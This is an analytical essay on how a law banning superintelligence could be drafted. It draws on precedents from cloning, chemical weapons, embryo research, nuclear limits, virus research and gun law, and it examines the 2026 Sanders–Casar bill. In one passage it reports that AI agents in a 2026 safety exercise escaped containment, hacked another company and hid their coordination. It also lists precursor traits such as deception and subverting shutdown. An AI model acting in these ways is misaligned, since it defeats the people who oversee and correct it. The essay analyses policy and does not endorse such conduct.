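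Purpose means consciously aiming for the result. The founders of Safe Superintelligence would meet this test by their own account. Executives who wanted only a better coding agent would not, even if they thought superintelligence might follow. Knowledge means being practically certain of the result, and nobody starting a training run can be practically certain what the finished model will do. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. It comes closest to what campaigners fear, and a company could not escape it by changing its mission statement. But a jury would have to decide how large the risk was and whether the benefits justified it, questions on which leading experts disagree, so companies would again have to guess how a court would judge them.

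The prosecutor would also have to show whose intention counts as the company's. English courts have traditionally looked for someone senior enough to represent the company's "directing mind", while US federal courts can attribute an ordinary employee's intention to the company. An engineer's message about building superintelligence could therefore matter a great deal in a US federal court but very little in an English one.

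Internal plans are better evidence of a company's aims than public statements. Thousands of people can't easily work towards a goal that nobody writes down, and how a company allocates its chips shows its priorities. Investigators could demand these records, and employees could report a disguised project. But a plan to double the length of task that an agent can finish fits both superintelligence work and ordinary product development. If the law punished companies for describing such a plan as superintelligence work, their lawyers would make sure that everyone called it product development.

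Research agendas can be more specific. OpenAI has set a date for its goal of building an automated AI researcher, and a regulator could check progress towards it. But OpenAI has a respectable reason for wanting one, arguing that it could also research how to keep AI safe. OpenAI also argues that its interest in automated research does not mean it should necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement. If the law depended on purpose, a prosecutor would have to prove that the dangerous purpose was the real one. Lawmakers could instead ban automated AI research whatever the reason for it. That might be a better law, but it would define the offence by activity and no longer require proof of intent.

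Courts sometimes classify an item by its likely use rather than its seller's intent. In *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court interpreted a law on equipment "primarily intended" for drug use, and held that the phrase referred to the item's likely use, whatever the seller privately intended. The international ban on chemical weapons also depends on purpose, since many toxic chemicals have peaceful uses. But a likely-use test would permit almost every frontier model, because nearly all of their likely uses are ordinary. The European Union's AI Act had a related problem, since much of it depends on a system's intended purpose. Lawmakers had to add separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose.

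Even perfect evidence of intent would not satisfy the second test. If superintelligence is uncontrollable, it is just as dangerous when a company builds it while trying only to make AI better at programming.

### Permitting tools

Lawmakers could draw the line by the kind of system a company is building rather than by what the company wants. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argued for developing powerful "tool AI" and barring systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, expects tools that stay under human control to provide most of the benefits people hope for, including medical and scientific advances.

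In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre explained how the law could encourage this. A company whose system had all three properties would face strict liability, meaning it would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if the company had taken every care. It could return to ordinary liability, which depends on fault, by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A modest personal assistant might be general and autonomous but weak. A brilliant question-answering system would be general and capable but passive, since it would do nothing by itself.

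The cleverest part of this proposal is that developers would have to prove that a system wasn't dangerous, instead of officials having to prove that it was. Vague wording does less damage under such a rule, since a company that leaves officials in doubt loses the exemption. To stop superintelligence itself, however, Aguirre proposes hard limits on computation instead of relying on this distinction, because he thinks that a prohibition needs crisp definitions and that AGI is hard to define crisply.

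Passivity is particularly hard to guarantee. A model that only answers questions becomes an agent as soon as someone writes a program that asks it for the next command, runs the command and reports the result. In 2023 a developer released such a program, AutoGPT, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. An inspector who examined only the model could correctly find it passive, even though a customer could turn it into an agent in an afternoon.

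Aguirre's proposal offers a partial answer by imposing liability for both creating and operating a dangerous system. An injured person could recover full damages from any of the companies responsible, so a model's maker would have good reason to control what customers built with it. This works if the maker runs the model on its own computers and can cut a customer off, but it works badly once the weights are public. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks, and wants regulators to license the most capable systems before companies develop them.

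Competition is a second difficulty. Gwern Branwen, a writer on technology, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will tend to outperform tools because they can choose which information to gather, which experiment to run and how long to think. A tool has to wait for a person at each step, and its owner still has to pay that person. Aguirre largely agrees about the incentives, and thinks companies are racing towards AGI because they could capture much of the money that now goes to human workers. He argues that governments must therefore act, because a company that held back alone would lose out to its competitors, and a rule for everyone would remove that disadvantage.

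People still contribute to agents' work. In its September report, OpenAI found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful research tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. That supports Aguirre's claim that supervised AI can be very useful, but as agents finish more of these tasks alone, requiring supervision will cost businesses more.

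### Many services, or no goals at all

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that a single general agent would add little of value to what he called "comprehensive AI services". These would be a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. People would choose the goals, and no system would need long-term plans of its own.

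Drexler's proposal would make a poor exemption from a ban because it permits AI services to improve AI services, the feedback loop that many supporters of a ban most want to prevent. He thought the loop would be safer if it ran through many limited systems under human direction. OpenAI's research department already works this way in some ways, since its researchers assign separate tasks, increasingly to four or more agents at once, and judge the results. But agents given limited tasks don't always stay within them. During a safety exercise in 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI agents escaped containment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their coordination.

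The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would remove the goals as well. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Developers would train it to explain the world rather than to please people or achieve results, so it would have no goal that it could advance by deceiving people.

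This idea could give inspectors something to check, because it depends partly on how a company trains its model. A law might forbid training that rewards a model for the results of its actions. That rule would be fairly clear, but it would also ban a standard way of training coding agents, so it could shut down much of today's AI market.

It would not solve the assembly problem either, because a person could ask a Scientist AI which action would be most likely to achieve some goal, carry out the answer and ask again. Bengio and colleagues accept that rules on use are needed alongside good technical design. They also suggest using the system as a guard that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause serious harm, with other software blocking the action if the probability is too high. That might make agents safer, but a law that allowed it would permit supervised agents, and officials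 would have to judge whether the supervision was good enough.

### Exemptions for medicine and driving

The simplest way to protect useful AI is to exempt particular fields. A model that reads X-rays or steers a car poses little risk of becoming superintelligent, and banning it would be unpopular. But general models often beat specialised ones at the tasks the specialised models were built for. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4 on questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. It answered more than 90% correctly with carefully designed instructions and no extra medical training. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with additional medical training, had scored 86.5%. Med-PaLM 2 was itself a general language model before Google specialised it, so even a company that wanted only a medical product might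 start by training a much broader model.

The wording of an exemption therefore matters. If a law exempts AI "for medical use", a company can train a general model as capable as it likes and sell it to hospitals. Microsoft's Suleyman has already named medicine as one of the first aims of humanist superintelligence. If the law instead exempts only systems that can do nothing but medical tasks, the company has to show that its model can't do much else.

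For many narrow systems that is easy to show. The software in a self-driving car produces steering and braking commands, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold produces predictions of protein shapes. An inspector can confirm from the design that neither will write a computer program. Some narrow systems, such as one that designs toxins, are dangerous for other reasons, but a legislature can deal with those in a separate law. A hospital could keep using its X-ray reader under the exemption. If it also wanted a general model to talk to patients and write up their notes, that model would have to pass the same test as any other frontier AI.

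## Did bans on cloning, nerve agents and other hazards rest on natural lines?

Most older limits on dangerous technology did not depend on a sharp natural boundary. Britain's ban on cloning babies comes closest to depending on one, because it uses a real difference in how an embryo begins. The limits on embryo research, enriched uranium and nuclear tests are numbers chosen on a continuous scale, and some have lasted for decades. Lawmakers could choose a line for AI too, but chosen lines have worked best where few people had a good reason to operate near them, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to operate near theirs.

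### The argument from vagueness

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for a worldwide ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He argued that governments could enforce it because advanced AI, like a nuclear weapon, requires a large industrial process that outsiders can trace. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on AI's social and economic impact, replied in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that the proposal was "defective on its face". He wrote that there is "no black line test" to distinguish current AI from superintelligence, and no way to identify which advanced research leads towards it. In his view, a ban could work only by stopping all related research and taking every frontier system off the market.

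The first half of this objection resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps of sand. One grain is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Applying that rule a million times implies that a million grains are not a heap. That is absurd, so the rule must fail somewhere, even though nobody can say at which grain. The same reasoning about AI would be that each model is only slightly better than the last, so if today's model is not superintelligent, no later one will be.

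Legislatures often deal with this problem. Many countries make people adults at 18, although nobody's judgement suddenly changes on that birthday and some 17-year-olds are wiser than some 20-year-olds. The rule is useful because five-year-olds and thirty-year-olds clearly differ, and because everyone can work out who is 18. Vagueness means only that somebody has to choose the exact point and that people close to it will have grounds to complain.

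Kaplan's own proposal would require such a choice. He wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve "at least the more powerful" AI systems, so a regulator would have to decide how powerful a system must be before it needs approval.

Two of his other points are harder to answer. He regards intelligence as a collection of separate abilities that may not be quantifiable, and drawing a line on a single scale, such as age, is much easier than ranking systems that are each better at different things. He also points out that superintelligence doesn't exist. A legislature that sets an age of majority knows what adults are like, whereas one that bans superintelligence has only a description of what it is banning. His complaint about research is separate, since it depends on how much ordinary AI work a line would prohibit.

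### Cloning

A human embryo normally begins when a sperm fertilises an egg. To clone an animal, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg, which holds nearly all the egg's DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell from that animal. The egg then develops into an embryo that is almost a genetic copy of the animal. Biologists call this cell nuclear replacement, and it produced Dolly the sheep in 1996.

Britain's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation. The drafters deliberately left the word "cloning" out of the offence. Lord Hunt, the health minister who introduced the bill, told Parliament that such terms meant different things to different people in a fast-moving science (Hansard, 2001). Clinics could still implant embryos created by fertilisation if they had a licence.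 The ban depended only on how the embryo was created, which a doctor would know before implanting it, without having to predict anything about the child.

Fertilisation is about as natural a line as a lawmaker could hope for, but Parliament's cloning offence also depends on implantation, which was a policy choice. A cloned embryo in a dish is biologically the same as one a doctor is about to implant. The government banned only the implanting because it wanted scientists to use cloned embryos, under licence, to study diseases such as Parkinson's.

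Parliament had tried to prevent cloning once before, by banning a specific technique. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* prohibited replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell. *Never mind the law on cloning*, published by BioNews, explained that scientists later developed a method that put the new nucleus into an egg instead, so strictly speaking the prohibition did not cover it. The regulator could still refuse a licence for cloning if its powers covered cloned embryos. But the 1990 Act defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete", and this method of cloning does not involve fertilisation.

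Government lawyers had advised in 1997 that a court would look past this wording to Parliament's purpose. The Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed all research on cloned embryos, decided to test that advice. In *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* (2001), a High Court judge took the words literally and held that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos. For the moment, anyone in Britain could legally make and implant one. According to the Department of Health's explanatory notes to the new Act, the judge ruled on 15 November and the ban became law on 4 December.

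The government also appealed, and won. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), the country's highest court held that the phrase about fertilisation settled when the law began to protect an embryo, and did not exclude embryos made in other ways. Lord Bingham warned that if judges always read statutes literally, drafters would have to provide for every contingency. In BioNews, *Shoddy judgement from law lords* objected that on this reading the 1990 Act would also cover embryos made from two sperm or two eggs, which Parliament had never discussed.

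The result offers some reassurance to anyone drafting an AI ban, since a sensible court can apply a law to technology that legislators did not foresee. But the final ruling took 16 months, and courts are usually less willing to read a statute broadly when someone faces prison under it. Companies would also find it harder to predict how a judge would apply the law.

The replacement Act also had gaps. Baroness Knight complained during the debate that it would not stop anyone from growing a cloned embryo in an artificial womb or implanting one in an animal, and that nobody knew whether it covered a hybrid of a human cell and an animal's egg. In 2008 Parliament replaced the ban with a list of what was allowed. A clinic may now implant only a "permitted" embryo, made from an ordinary egg and sperm with unaltered DNA. This handles new techniques better, because anything the law does not expressly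 permit is illegal.

No large industry wanted to clone babies, but there was a small legitimate demand for a treatment near the legal line. Some women have faults in the small amount of DNA carried by their mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, and can pass on a fatal disease. Doctors can prevent this by moving the nuclear DNA from the woman's egg or embryo into a donor's, which is technically close to cloning. The 2008 law allowed for an exception, and Parliament approved one in 2015. Earl Howe, a health minister, pointed out in Hansard's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015 Debate* (2015) that the donor would contribute 37 genes, compared with more than 20,000 in the nucleus. Parliament could permit this one treatment without weakening the rest of the ban because doctors could describe exactly what they wanted to do.

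### Nerve agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no natural line, because many poisons are also useful. Its drafters combined a broad prohibition based on purpose with lists of particular chemicals. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as farming or medicine, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. This test, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

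Inspectors can't check intentions at every chemical plant in the world, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A chemical's schedule depends on its commercial use as well as its toxicity. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that companies do not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 is for chemicals that may be made in such quantities.

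Phosgene is in Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It caused most of the deaths from gas in the First World War, and factories now use it to make polyurethane foam and polycarbonate plastic. A ban on everything as poisonous as phosgene would have closed much of the plastics industry. The treaty instead prohibits its use as a weapon and requires governments to declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of it a year.

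Purpose is easier to judge for chemicals than for AI companies, because the type and quantity of a chemical often indicate what it is for, while the size of an AI training run does not. For example, a plastics factory has no need for phosgene in artillery shells, and no medical use requires a tonne of sarin.

The schedules have not kept up with the chemistry. The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents before the treaty took force, but no schedule listed them in March 2018, when someone used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury (Arms Control Association, *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*). The same agent poisoned two more people nearby that June, one of whom died. Kelle (2022) reports in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an amendment that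 October, Russia made a rival proposal in November, and the member states adopted versions of both a year later. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

The three countries tried to cover molecules before chemists made them by listing whole families. In one family, a chemist can attach different carbon chains at four places. Two places have 880 options each, and the other two have 386,760 combinations between them, which makes about 300 billion molecules (880 × 880 × 386,760), not counting those with ring-shaped chains. Russia objected that some of these molecules might not be very toxic and that there might be dangerous agents outside the families. Its own version covered only seven molecules of this type.

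In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new lists took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a nerve agent that neither list included. It combined features of two of the newly listed groups. Kelle concluded that no list will ever be complete, however long or sophisticated. The poison was still a banned weapon because the general-purpose criterion applied. An AI law that listed particular designs or training methods would need a similar general rule behind it, but one that did not depend on what a company says it intends.

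### The 14-day limit on embryos

In 1982 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the ethics of test-tube babies and embryo research. Its 1984 report recommended that scientists stop growing any human embryo in the laboratory after 14 days. The committee accepted that development is continuous, with no single biological point at which research must stop, but it wanted a precise limit, partly to reassure the public. One medical college had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form.

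The 14-day limit has some basis in biology. At about two weeks a faint line called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form, and after that an embryo rarely splits into twins. Some people see this as the beginning of an individual. Others believe that an embryo deserves full protection from fertilisation onwards, or only much later. Parliament's 1990 Act requires scientists to stop work on an embryo when the streak appears, and assumes that it has appeared by the end of day 14, so an inspector only has to count the days. Warnock later wrote that the exact number mattered less than having a fixed number of days.

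For three decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos hardly restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Scientists then began to press for a longer limit so they could study why so many pregnancies fail. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed work beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research and recommended reviewing such experiments case by case. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days.

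Some researchers may not have to wait for the 14-day limit on embryo research to change. In 2023 scientists used stem cells, without sperm or eggs, to grow structures that closely resembled embryos about 14 days old. Counting days from fertilisation doesn't work for these structures, because they don't come from fertilisation and can skip the early stages of development. The day count was a good measure of development only while all embryos developed in the same way and at roughly the same speed.

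### Uranium and plutonium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Most nuclear power stations use fuel enriched to 3–5%, and bomb designers prefer about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, calls uranium "highly enriched" at 20% or above.

There are good physical reasons to draw a line somewhere around 20% enrichment, though nothing changes suddenly at that level. A bare sphere of uranium enriched to 90% can sustain an explosive chain reaction at roughly 50 kilograms. At 20% it takes several hundred kilograms, which would make a very impractical bomb. Few civilian facilities need anything above 20%, apart from some research reactors and medical isotope producers, many of which have switched to lower enrichment.

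The enrichment percentage can mislead about how far a country is from a bomb. Enrichment gets easier as it progresses because less unwanted uranium is left to remove. By the standard formula for enrichment effort, with 0.3% of uranium-235 left in the waste, a plant that has reached 5% has done about two-thirds of the work needed for 90%. At 20% it has done nearly nine-tenths. A government that waited for 80% enrichment before reacting would have almost no time left.

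The IAEA also uses weights. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material with which the agency cannot rule out someone making a first bomb. It sets this amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, but critics consider them too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

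*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* presents these weights as a model for AI law, arguing that nuclear treaties succeeded because they banned specific precursors with exact thresholds instead of "extinction-risk weapons". But the IAEA uses the weights to decide how closely to monitor nuclear material, not to limit what a country may own. Japan legally holds more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, thousands of times the 8-kilogram figure. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, compared with a year for low-enriched uranium. A rough number can work well for deciding whom to inspect, because a mistake leads to an extra visit or a late one, but a number that decides whether a whole project is legal has to be much more accurate.

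### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons underground, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The figure was a diplomatic compromise. A 140-kiloton weapon can destroy a city almost as thoroughly as a 160-kiloton one, and designers could test a large weapon at reduced power and calculate how it would perform at full power. The treaty restricted some new designs of very large warheads, but its limit matched the danger only loosely.

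The two governments also had trouble measuring the explosions. Each estimated the size of the other's tests from shock waves in the ground, which some rock carries much better than others. The main Soviet site, in what is now Kazakhstan, sat on harder and more stable rock than the American one in Nevada. When American analysts judged Soviet tests by Nevada's standards, an explosion within the limit could look two or three times too large. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many seismologists believed that it was complying. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty finally took legal effect in 1990.

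Designers can't predict exactly how powerful a new weapon will be, so the negotiators agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. This allowance was harmless, because an explosion of 155 kilotons is hardly worse than one of 150. AI developers can't predict their results exactly either, but a similar allowance in a ban on superintelligence could be far more dangerous.

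### Dangerous virus research

Drafters have had more trouble when they tried to define the hazard itself. "Gain-of-function" research gives a virus or other organism a new or stronger ability. Much of this research is harmless, and some helps produce vaccines. In 2014, after experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets through the air, the US government paused funding for work that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more infectious.

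A review system replaced the pause in 2017. It covered experiments expected to create or use an enhanced virus that was likely to be both very virulent and able to spread uncontrollably among people. Officials wrote a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered them to revise or replace it. His order gave another definition, which covered research that could have any of seven harmful results.

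These definitions follow the danger closely in principle, but someone has to apply them before the experiment, when nobody knows the result. They also need a point of comparison. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the original Covid-19 virus with the spike protein of the milder Omicron variant. The new virus killed 80% of a group of laboratory mice, while Omicron killed none and the original virus killed all of them. Critics said that the researchers had made Omicron more dangerous, and the university said that they had made the original virus less dangerous. Both descriptions were correct. An AI law that banned "substantial improvement" in a model would also have to specify which earlier model to compare it with.

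### The 1994 assault weapons ban

Congress made a different mistake in 1994, when it banned new "assault weapons" for civilians. It wanted to outlaw military-style guns but not hunting rifles, although both can be semi-automatic, meaning they fire one shot per trigger pull and reload themselves. The law banned particular models by name, along with any semi-automatic rifle that had a detachable magazine and at least two of five features: a folding or telescoping stock, a prominent pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor or a barrel threaded for one, and a grenade launcher.

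Anyone could check these features, so the rule was easy to apply. Critics said the rule had little to do with how deadly a gun was, because removing a bayonet mount doesn't change how fast a rifle fires or how much damage its bullets do. Supporters replied that a pistol grip helps a shooter control rapid fire and that a folding stock makes a rifle easier to hide. Their argument is reasonable for some of the features, but manufacturers soon sold very similar rifles without the bayonet mounts and flash suppressors.

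The same law banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds. This rule was more closely tied to the danger, since it limited how many shots a person could fire without reloading, and manufacturers could not satisfy it with a cosmetic change. But people could keep the millions of larger magazines they already owned. The criminologist Christopher Koper, who evaluated the law for the Justice Department in 2004, found that any effect on gun violence was still too small to measure reliably. Congress let the ban expire that year.

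### The cases compared

| Case | What officials check | How closely this follows the hazard | Legitimate demand near the line | How the line changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning babies (UK) | How an embryo began, and whether someone implants it | Closely | Small, mainly mitochondrial disease | Parliament amends the law or approves exceptions |
| Chemical weapons | Purpose and quantity, with lists for inspection | Purpose closely, lists loosely | Large for phosgene, tiny for nerve agents | Member states amend the lists |
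| Embryo research (UK) | Days since fertilisation | People disagree about what the harm is | Almost none until 2016, then growing | Parliament amends the law |
| Enriched uranium | Percentage of uranium-235, and weight | Fairly closely | Small above 20% | The IAEA can revise its categories, but seldom does |
| Nuclear tests | Explosive force | Loosely | Very little | The two governments renegotiate |
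| Virus research (US) | Expected result of an experiment | Closely, if anyone can predict the result | Considerable | Officials rewrite the policy |
| Assault weapons (US) | Features, models and magazine size | Features loosely, magazine size better | Large | Congress passes a new law |

No single factor explains which lines lasted. The nuclear test limit matched the danger poorly but survived, partly because both governments wanted to keep it and could do most of the testing they needed below it. The definitions of virus research matched the danger much more closely but changed repeatedly.

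### Which of these conditions AI meets

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about a proposed treaty, draws on the nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and on the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The speaker claims only that governments have done similar things before "to some extent". That is fair, because AI shares some of the conditions that helped these agreements but lacks others.

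AI most resembles nuclear technology in how few organisations can work at the frontier. Miotti notes that one Taiwanese company makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company builds the machines needed to make them. Officials can also count the chips and the computation in a large training run, much as they weigh uranium. But the amount of uranium-235 needed for an explosion will not change, while AI engineers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Miotti expects that within several years superintelligence could need so few resources that nobody could monitor the work. The stem-cell embryos are a better guide here than uranium, because there too a new method meant the number no longer measured what it was meant to measure.

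People also have to agree roughly on the harm a ban is meant to prevent. Almost every government condemned chemical warfare and human cloning, and everyone knew what a gas attack or a nuclear explosion was like. The campaign against superintelligence has support from across the political spectrum, but Kaplan and many others think the danger is imaginary. Agreement could form quickly after a serious accident, as it did on Novichok after the Salisbury poisonings.

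AI compares worst with the earlier cases on legitimate demand. Hardly anyone needs uranium enriched to levels in the wide range between ordinary power-station fuel and bomb material, so a line at 20% inconveniences very few people. AI has no such gap, because customers want the next model as soon as it is better than the last. Industry gave up profitable chemicals fairly readily under the Montreal Protocol because it had developed substitutes that did the same job in refrigerators and spray cans. Narrow AI could replace frontier models for some uses, but not for most of what a general assistant does.

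A line for AI would also have to change much faster than most of these did. Governments took 27 months after the Salisbury attack to add Novichok agents to the list. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, the best models would gain about 31 points in that time, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The Montreal Protocol is quicker to change because its members can vote to tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers, and the change binds every member without each parliament having to ratify it. Scher and colleagues want something similar for AI, with thresholds that could change after the treaty took effect and a rule requiring as few countries as possible to agree to a change.

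Acting quickly would not help if officials found out that the limit was too high only when someone built a superintelligence. A legislature could extend the embryo limit by weeks and reverse the change if it disliked the result. But a limit on superintelligence would need a wide safety margin from the start, which would move the line down towards models already in use, where legitimate demand is greatest.

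## What would the bills of 2026 prohibit?

The best-known bill of 2026 would set its limit low enough to cover AI that companies already use. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and any system that shows one of six traits that might lead to it. It would also pause work on other large models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The ban on the six traits would probably affect companies most, since several of the descriptions already fit the best models.

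The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, but later bills may reuse its wording. Del Schlangen reported in the libertarian magazine Reason in November that Casar now wants a short bill against recursive self-improvement, and that Casar pointed to S. 5493 when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work.

### Matching people or exceeding them

The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September counted a system as superintelligence if it could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill they introduced appears to require a system to exceed humans, since none of three accounts of it mentions matching them. The Associated Press, which received the bill first, described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" (*‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, Fortune, 2026). *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed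 by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) uses the same verb. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which cites the bill's text, describes the test as beating human performance in most domains or tasks.

Without the word "match", the definition no longer covers AGI in the usual sense of AI roughly as good as people. OpenAI's president has suggested that GPT-6 Astra might qualify as AGI, but under this definition his suggestion would be much weaker evidence against the company.

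The change may not protect OpenAI for long, though. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Such a system would come close to beating people "in most domains or tasks", so it could count as superintelligence under the bill. Companies also release better models every few months, so a model that only equalled people would soon be followed by one that beat them.

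"Exceed" is harder to prove than "match". If human experts already score 100% on a test, a model can show that it equals them but not that it is better. The Remote Labor Index counts ties with professionals as successes, so the share of projects on which Claude Fable 5.2 did better than a professional may be lower than its score.

The accounts of the bill also don't specify which people an AI must outperform to count as superintelligent. Fable 5.2 would outscore an average adult in most academic subjects, but it falls short of professionals on most freelance projects. A prosecutor could call it superintelligent because it outscores average adults, and Anthropic's lawyers could reply that the right comparison is with professionals. The lawyers might well win, because US courts generally resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute's meaning in the defendant's favour, a principle called lenity.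 The ban would then start to apply later than some of its supporters expect.

Josh Hawley's earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, defines superintelligence more narrowly. It would make developers submit advanced systems for government testing, with fines of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises the bill's definition of a superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself. A highly capable system that only answered questions would fall outside this definition but could meet the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

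| Text | Comparison with people | Range of tasks | What else the definition covers or requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Significantly outperforms all of them | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Nothing |
| Hawley's bill, 2025 | Matches or exceeds them | Most | Also requires long autonomous operation and potential self-modification |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds them | A broad range | Also covers any system able to disempower humanity |
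| Sanders and Casar's bill, 23 September 2026 | Exceeds them | Most | Also covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity |

The September summary also covered AI that someone could "easily" modify to reach the threshold. This would help cover passive models, which a customer can turn into agents by adding a simple program. But a change that takes a frontier company an afternoon might take a hobbyist years, and the summary didn't specify for whom the change must be easy.

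### Defining superintelligence by what it could do to people

The bill's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including narrow systems that the first definition misses. But nobody can safely test for this ability, which also depends partly on the world outside the model. In principle, a company could possess an illegal system because a customer had put the model in charge of a power grid.

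Katalina Hernández, the lawyer who offered the weights used in nuclear inspections as a model for AI law, objects to definitions of this kind. She argues that a law on extinction risk has to work before the harm occurs, but a ban on AI that "could cause extinction" describes the harm, not anything an inspector could find beforehand. The developer can deny that its system would cause a catastrophe until one happens, and by then there may be no court left to hear the case. Hernández wants the law to name precursor abilities, such as copying itself to other computers or systematically deceiving people, and to hold developers liable for building a system that has them, regardless of intent.

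Some people reply that campaigners don't have to write statutes, just as opponents of assault rifles could ask for a ban and leave the definition to Congress. Hernández accepts that a slogan can be less precise than a law, but she thinks campaigners should be able to name the thresholds they want when asked. The 1994 assault weapons ban supports her view, since the details Congress chose let manufacturers keep selling very similar rifles.

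One could also answer that the Sanders–Casar definition concerns an ability rather than an event, and the law often regulates abilities that nobody has exercised. For example, inspectors can classify a liquid as flammable by heating a small sample until its vapour ignites. This works because the sample behaves like the rest of the liquid and chemists agree on the test. But a weaker model is not a sample of a stronger one in this sense, and nobody has a test that shows when a system could defeat every human attempt to stop it.

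A better reply is to make the developer prove that its system is safe, as the makers of new medicines must. A regulator could then refuse a licence to any company that could not rule out a takeover by its system. In a criminal trial, however, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so doubt about what a system could do would help the defence. The second definition would therefore work better as guidance for a licensing authority than as part of a crime punishable by prison.

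### The six precursor traits

Sanders and Casar also did roughly what Hernández recommends. According to Schlangen in Reason, their bill counts any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence as a precursor characteristic, and names six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call named three more: the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which Sanders's office placed under the ban in its first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

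Most of these traits come in degrees, so what the bill would prohibit depends largely on how broadly a court reads them. The examples and narrower readings below are illustrations and do not come from the bill.

| Trait | A broad reading would cover | A narrow reading would cover |
|---|---|---|
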